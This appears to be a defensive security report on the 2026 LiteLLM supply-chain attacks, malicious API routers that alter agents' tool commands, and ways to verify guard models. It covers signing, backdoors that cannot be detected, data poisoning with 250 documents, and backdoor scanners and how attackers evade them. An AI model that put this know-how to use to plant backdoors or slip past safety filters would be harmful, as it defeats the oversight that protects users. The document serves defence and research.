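Reports in August 2026 that the March attack had affected 2,500 organisations were based on files the attackers had stolen. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 of these files and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). The article warns that these totals "are not a victim count", and its headline gives a lower figure of more than 2,100.

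eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes what is probably the same material. Another company, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 files. It included 118,829 records from automated build systems, linked to 2,488 business domains.

The figures changed meaning as others repeated them. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and 434,000 "software pipelines". But 434,000 was the number of files. Only about 27% of the files in Hudson Rock's archive were records from build systems, and one system can produce many records. CloudSEK attributed its files to the attackers' wider campaign, which had also spread a tampered Trivy, so some of the organisations may never have installed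 the tampered LiteLLM.

The safest reading is that the attackers held files mentioning about 2,500 organisations. It is not publicly known how many of those files contained a working key. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, separated the steps and began signing its container images. The next attack came through a different weakness. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The key still worked 136 days later, when an attacker used it to enter the tool.

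The tool's agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. To let them do this, LiteLLM had given the tool an access token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, and the token carried all the owner's powers. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so the attacker faced no further identity check, even for sensitive actions. The attacker also used the token to steal tokens from two engineers.

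The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | The attacker enters the internal tool and takes the GitHub tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides protections and points the release system at a lookalike copy of the source code |
| 11:39 | The release system publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
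| 11:46 | Tampered container images appear |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

LiteLLM's approval rules slowed the attacker down. The attacker first tried to get the change to the release system approved in the normal way and failed, then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. Publishing a version usually also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway, though that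 would have left more obvious traces.

The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and the container images for about two and a half hours. LiteLLM learned of the attack before six in the morning in California, and staff had to wake the people with access to the image registry. This time, using the official images did not protect customers. Cornelißen reports that the "latest" and "main-stable" labels both pointed to tampered images, so a customer who had chosen the stable version could receive one. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

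According to Martin's (2026) article for The Record, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. The rate was about 470 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The rate may have been lower because some users had stopped installing new versions automatically, but the comparison is weak evidence because the counts come from different organisations and cover different times of day.

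The October version stole credentials and could load further programs onto the machine. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that this version ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. It also took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such logins to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

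### Stolen keys and safety filters

LiteLLM's reports on the two incidents describe stolen credentials and, in October, the ability to load further programs, but do not mention any change to a filter. In March, however, the tampered code was in the gateway's own server program, where it could have skipped a filter, changed its threshold or erased its logs. LiteLLM can't learn everything the attackers later did on customers' machines by inspecting its own packages.

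A customer who installed one of these versions could compare the gateway's filter settings with a copy saved before the attack, and could also send the gateway a fixed set of test prompts that the filter should block. Both checks should run on a freshly built machine with a known good version of the software, because an attacker who still controls the old machine could falsify the results.

Stolen keys can undermine safety measures even if every filter remains intact. An attacker who sends requests directly to the provider bypasses the victim's gateway, filters and logs. Only the provider's own protections still apply, and these are weaker too, because suspending frequently flagged accounts does little to stop an attacker who has stolen many accounts. Each suspension also cuts off a legitimate customer. The attackers in the LiteLLM cases are not known to have used stolen keys to search for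 jailbreaks.

### Routers that change the answers

Some developers send their requests through a router that a stranger runs, often to reach several models through one account. They then depend on the honesty of the operator as well as the security of the software. Liu and colleagues tested 428 such services for *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), a measurement study of malicious intermediaries. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) summarises the results:

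| Behaviour | Routers | Share of 428 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious instructions for the user's tools | 9 | 2.1% |
| Misused credentials that passed through them | 18 | 4.2% |
| Adapted their behaviour to avoid detection | 2 | 0.5% |

These percentages are shares of the routers studied, not of the users or requests affected. A popular malicious router would do far more harm than an obscure one. The percentages also do not apply to companies that run LiteLLM themselves, since a company has no motive to tamper with its own traffic. The study may have missed some malicious routers, because those that adapt their behaviour can appear harmless during a short test.

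Changed answers are most dangerous when an AI agent acts on them. A model may reply to an agent with a command for one of the agent's tools, and if the router changes that command, the agent carries out the changed version. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* considers coding agents the clearest case because they can run commands and install software with the developer's authority. The developer has a chance to notice a changed command only if the agent asks for confirmation before running it.

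A provider's output filter cannot prevent this because it reads the answer before the router changes it. A filter on the developer's machine could check the text that arrives, but it would have to recognise harmful commands that may look like ordinary programming work. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* presents a test system that measures how well such defences work by replaying recorded sessions with changes at four levels of subtlety.

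### Controls that would have broken the chains

No single measure would have stopped both LiteLLM attacks at every step. The table shows what each would probably have done.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed keys | Might have prevented the break-in at Trivy | Would have kept the attacker out of the internal tool |
| Pinned versions | Would have protected users and perhaps LiteLLM's build system | Would have protected users |
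| A three-day delay before updates | Would have protected users | Would have protected users |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have left much less to steal | Did not help, because LiteLLM's own system published the release |
| Separate approval of releases | Would not have stopped direct uploads | Slowed the attacker until the owner's token overrode it |
| Signed releases | Would have exposed the packages to users who checked | Did not help, because LiteLLM's own system signed the release |

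**Revoking a key** means making it stop working. Deleting it from a public page leaves any copies valid, and issuing a new key may leave the old one active. Staff can confirm that a key has been revoked by trying to log in with it. After the October attack, LiteLLM began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached.

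**Pinning** fixes the version of each component, so that a build system doesn't install whatever is newest. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned. For someone who installs the newest version at regular intervals, the risk is roughly

chance of installing the tampered version = time it was available / time between installations

up to a maximum of 100%. In March, a system that rebuilt once a day had about an 11% chance, and one that rebuilt every two hours was certain to install it.

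Pinning software to a version name alone gives weak protection because someone can make the same name point to different code. The attackers did this with 75 of the 76 version labels for Trivy's GitHub automation, pointing them to tampered code. PyPI therefore recommends lock files that also record each package's hash, which reveals any change. Lock files protect users only if the recorded version is safe, and somebody still has to decide when to update it.

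**A delay before updates** gives other people time to find a problem. PyPI suggests three days as an example, far longer than either tampered version of LiteLLM was available. The delay can work even if everyone adopts it, provided that enough security researchers keep examining new packages without using them in real work. If every user had waited, nobody would have had the crash that revealed the March attack, but one such researcher reported the October attack within half an hour.

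The main drawback of a delay is that security fixes arrive late too. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can now use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users have time to install the fix. It therefore plans a private registry that will provide fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. PyPI recommends letting security fixes skip the delay, which some update tools already do by default.

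Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Under PyPI's "trusted publishing" scheme, an approved build system receives a new credential for each release and must use it almost immediately. LiteLLM adopted the scheme after March. This removed the long-lived PyPI credential that the attackers had stolen, but the scheme cannot verify whether an employee or an intruder is directing the approved system.

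A shorter lifetime for the GitHub token would also have helped only partly in October, because the attacker could have gotten a new one from the internal tool while the master key still worked. Restricting the token's permissions would have been more effective. The agents needed to propose changes, and with a token that allowed only that, the attacker could not have switched off the release system's protections.

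Separate approval works only if the person who asks for a release cannot also change the approval rule. LiteLLM's office device nearly met this condition, but the organisation's owner could change the setting that required it. An approval step outside GitHub, with its own login, would have forced the attacker to break into a second system. But urgent fixes would have to wait for whoever controls that step, and LiteLLM had relaxed its rule to release fixes faster.

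Signatures let users check where a release came from. Dholakia and Jaff had said after March that signatures would keep users safe even if someone stole the publishing credentials. That is true for a package uploaded from outside, but in October the attacker controlled the system that signed releases. In November LiteLLM switched to a method that needs no stored signing key, so there is no key to steal, but an attacker who can direct the release system could still get a signature. Signatures on model files, like those on software, prove only where a file came from.

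A model provider could also **sign each answer**. The developer's software would check the signature with the provider's public key, and the check would fail if a router had changed even one character. The signature would have to cover the request as well, or a router could send a different question and return the signed answer to that. Gateways like LiteLLM convert answers into a common format, which breaks the signature. They could pass along the original with the converted version, but the developer's software would then have to check that the two match.

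Signed answers would not stop a router from reading prompts or stealing keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a sealed area of the processor, which hides the traffic from the operator and proves to the customer which program is running. That would help against a dishonest operator. It would not have protected customers who trusted the official release in the October attack, because they would have accepted proof that the machine was running LiteLLM 1.107.0.

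## Checking a model obtained from a supplier

A company that downloads a guard model, or builds a filter on someone else's base model, depends on the supplier for how the filter classifies content as well as for its software. The company needs to know whether the file is the one the supplier released, whether the supplier made it as described, and whether it contains hidden unwanted behaviour. Signatures and records help with the first two questions. The third is much harder, and cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test can settle it.

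### Hashes and signatures

A downloaded model is a folder of files that includes the weights, the tokenizer and the settings. All of these files can affect how a filter behaves. For example, a changed tokenizer can alter the input a guard model receives even if the weights are unchanged.

Model signing can cover the whole folder. The supplier's software calculates a hash of each file and lists the hashes and file names in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The supplier signs the manifest with a private key. The customer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone has changed a listed file since the signing, the check fails.

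A hash without a signature is weaker protection, especially if it is published on the same web page as the model, because an intruder who can replace the file can then replace the hash too.

According to Google (2025), signing is meant to let users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built the signing software within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that works with models of any format or size and with several kinds of key. Two months later the group presented a common signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

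NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the signing format.

A signature is useful only if the customer knows whose key to expect. The OpenSSF tool accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can make, so an impostor could sign a tampered model and the check would succeed. The customer has to learn the supplier's key or identity from a source the impostor doesn't control. Knowing the right key doesn't help if an attacker controls the supplier's release system, as happened in October 2026, when LiteLLM's system signed the tampered version 1.107.0.

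The supplier's signature also stops matching once the customer fine-tunes the model or converts it to a smaller format. The customer then has to sign the new files and keep a record of the originals.

In *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and their partners in other countries told developers to publish hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), covers what producers and users of models should do and sets out maturity levels for adopting signing.

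### Tampered models on public hubs

Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, at least one of which gave an attacker control of the computer that loaded it. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file runs no hidden code. Malware scanners can check the older formats, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls scanning and ordinary software security the first line of defence against this kind of tampering.

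A safe file format does not protect against harmful behaviour in a model's weights. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by altering an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing but otherwise worked normally. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real developer's. The file contained no malicious code for a scanner to find, but a customer who checked for the real developer's signature would have noticed the substitution. The demonstration did not involve a safety filter.

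### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record describes how a model was made, including the training code, the data and any base model. An AI bill of materials lists the model's components. If a dataset or base model later turns out to be compromised, a customer with these records can quickly find every filter that depends on it.

The records are only as reliable as whoever wrote them. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif writes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements, one for each stage from training data to the model's final output, with each statement referring to the previous stage. The draft is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard.

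A chain like that would make it hard to swap a dataset unnoticed after someone had signed for it, but it would not show that the data was clean when the supplier signed. A supplier could also sign a false account of how it trained the model.

In principle, the supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This method also only suits customers who want to rent computing power, since a customer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed program to check against. The paper's main result also shows that a supplier can follow the agreed program on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor through the random numbers that training uses.

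### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In Goldwasser and Kim's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate.

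Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can produce a classifier with such a key, and that nobody without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one in a reasonable amount of computing time. They proved two versions of the theorem, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Only the answers to chosen inputs | The weights, the design and the training data |
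| Which classifiers | Any | Two simple kinds of network with random first-layer weights |
| Cryptographic assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the other kind of network, a certain search for patterns in random data |
| What an outsider learns from one altered input | Nothing that helps to alter another | How to alter every other input |

Nearly all modern cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. In the black-box version, the classifier contains a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. A tester without the key cannot find any input on which the tampered classifier and the original give different results. However, a tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

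The white-box version closes that gap but applies to far fewer models. A test that reliably found this backdoor would also solve a lattice problem, which concerns short distances in a grid with many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on such problems being hard when they design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

According to Khilar's survey, later researchers have extended the white-box result. One group proved a similar result for pre-trained image models, and another showed that for a certain class of deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor. These proofs do not cover the large language models that companies use as guard models, so a good white-box test for them may still exist.

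The black-box result is more directly relevant to filters, because a filter is a classifier and many customers can use one only through a supplier's online service. Neither a high score on a test set nor months of red-teaming would rule out a key that lets any harmful request through.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary training. A customer who tried to build a filter on such a network would soon notice that it learned nothing. But most natural versions of the hidden signature check also survive further training.

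A supplier is in a stronger position than an insider who can edit only a classifier's training data. Kaneko proved that an attacker who works only through labels can't achieve this kind of cryptographic hiding, but that limit does not apply to a supplier who can write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko tried to install two backdoors through labels alone, each controlled by a secret key. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoor worked, but the defender could reconstruct it. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

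### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method runs the model on random inputs and works out the answer from those results, without using the input that an attacker may have altered. Suppose the correct scores lie on a straight line, and a customer wants the score at point 1. The model gives 5 at point 2 and 9 at point 4. The line through those results gives 3 at point 1, so the customer uses 3. A backdoor that made the model output 100 at point 1 would have no effect. The model may be wrong at a few of the random points, so the customer repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median.

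The method comes with conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average, which the customer can check with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The correct answers must nearly follow a simple mathematical form. The proofs cover straight-line relationships, polynomials, and yes-or-no rules of a type that includes shallow decision trees.
- The customer must know how ordinary inputs are distributed, so as to choose random ones that look ordinary.

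The customer usually has to take the second condition on trust. Goldwasser and colleagues do not need to assume that the supplier is honest, because the conditions concern only the model's measurable accuracy and the task.

The toy classifier described earlier comes close to meeting these conditions. Its total before the sigmoid is a linear function of the embedding, so a customer with a trustworthy embedding model could in principle apply the method to purchased weights. But the basic version of the method multiplies errors by an amount that grows with the number of entries in the embedding. With 1,000 entries, the theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. A refined version does better when the errors in the true labels are harmless noise.

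The theory fits real filters less closely, because whether a request is harmful is not a simple function of its words, and random strings of words are mostly nonsense from which the customer would learn little. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for practical models.

Another proposal is to add random noise to copies of each input and average the model's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input. But a supplier who expects the noise can design the backdoor to need a larger change, or make the model wrong for every input near the chosen input.

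*BadJudge* (2025) reports a more practical way to remove a backdoor from judge models, which grade other models' answers and so do a job similar to a filter's. One backdoor worked 94% of the time. Merging the judge's weights with another model's removed it and left ordinary accuracy about the same, while giving the judge examples in its prompt reduced the backdoor's success rate only to 75%. Merging generally requires two models with the same design, and usually the same base model. If the backdoor came from a shared base model, both models would have it.

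### What 250 poisoned documents can do to a base model

An honest supplier may still deliver a model with a backdoor, because base models learn from huge collections of public text that strangers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The larger models learned from proportionally more text.

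Training on 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size tested to produce gibberish when a secret phrase appeared, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attacker needed no more poisoned documents.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether AI agents that use tools learn a backdoor.

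The pre-training result is more a reason for caution about base models than evidence of a working attack on safety filters. If a guard model outputs gibberish instead of the verdict "safe", a harmful request would get through only if the surrounding program allows requests that have no clear verdict.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant or a filter. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. They note that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents. The finding that about 32 mislabelled examples can compromise a classifier is more direct evidence about filters, but the attacker in that case had access to the classifier's own training set.

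### Scanners for poisoned models

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers presented a scanner for downloaded language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the observation that models with backdoors memorise poisoned training examples unusually well. The scanner collects 510 samples of text that the model has memorised, looks for strings that keep recurring, and ranks them by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and less like the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked strings changes the model's behaviour.

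The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code.

An earlier scanner called BAIT came fairly close to Microsoft's on some models. On two groups of 12 models, it found 92% and 77% of the backdoors, while Microsoft's found 100% and 83%. On the smallest models, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours.

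Scanners that analyze a model's weights can do well on small models. Khilar's method initially flagged two of six clean models. After a correction for differences in how the models were trained, it flagged none of the clean ones and still detected every backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early test in which another scanner flagged all three backdoored models but also rated all five clean ones suspicious.

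| Scanner | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 | – |
| Khilar, corrected version | All | 0 of 6 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

False alarms matter because few models are likely to have backdoors. If 10 out of 10,000 models on a hub were poisoned, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 clean models. At a 20% false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 clean models.

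Microsoft's scanner works only on models that generate text, so it cannot scan detectors such as Prompt Guard, which output only a score. It could run on a guard model that writes its verdict, but the published version tests candidate triggers on harmless questions. A guard model would already call those safe, so a trigger that forces the verdict "safe" would not change the result. Anyone adapting the scanner for guard models would need to test candidate triggers on harmful requests, and nobody has reported doing so.

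Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a backdoor's trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, which makes the backdoor easier for a scanner to find. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. However, an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

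Backdoors triggered by a topic or situation are harder to find than those that respond to a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out such triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts closely related to the triggers of two publicly available backdoored models. None of those prompts set the backdoors off, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

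In most of these tests, the attackers did not try to avoid the scanner. The attack that defeats Khilar's method requires control of the training procedure, which a supplier has. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer attack defeated PEFTGuard, a scanner for the small add-on files that people use to adapt models.

Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor, but they noticed that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general. A customer who sees this weakness in a new guard model has good reason to reject it, even without finding a trigger. A clean scan is a much weaker reason to accept a model, particularly if the supplier knew which scanner the customer would use.

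### Filters from unrelated suppliers

A customer can limit the damage from a hidden backdoor by running a second filter from another supplier and blocking any request that either one flags. An attacker with the secret key to one filter's backdoor must still get the request past the other filter.

In this invented example, each filter normally misses 10% of harmful requests. How much the second filter helps depends on what the two have in common.

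| Situation | Harmful requests that pass both filters |
|---|---|
| The filters' misses are unrelated | 1% |
| The filters share most of their blind spots | about 8% |
| An attacker uses a backdoor in one filter | 10% |
| An attacker uses a backdoor in a base model that both share | up to 100% |

The third row assumes that the trigger has no effect on the second filter. Even then, the attacker gets one harmful request in ten through, compared with all of them if there were only one filter.

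Safety filters with different brand names can share the same base model. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron safety guard are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, so a backdoor in that model could carry over to both. Filters with different base models may have been trained on the same public collections of harmful prompts, or on examples written by the same language model. Two filters may also run behind the same gateway, where one compromised program could switch both off at once.

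Two filters sometimes make the same mistake because a request is hard to judge. A politely worded request that looks like office work can get past filters that have nothing in common. An attacker can also search for a prompt that fools both filters, and combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tested. A second supplier therefore protects better against a backdoor in one product than against evasion. Running two filters also costs more and raises more false alarms.

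Customers can measure how much two filters' misses overlap by giving both the same harmful prompts, preferably new ones, and counting how many get past both. If each filter misses 10% and they jointly miss 8%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, the second filter adds little. This test cannot reveal a shared backdoor, because the prompts would not contain its trigger. To check for that risk, the customer has to compare the two bills of materials for a common base model or dataset, which works only if both suppliers filled them in honestly.
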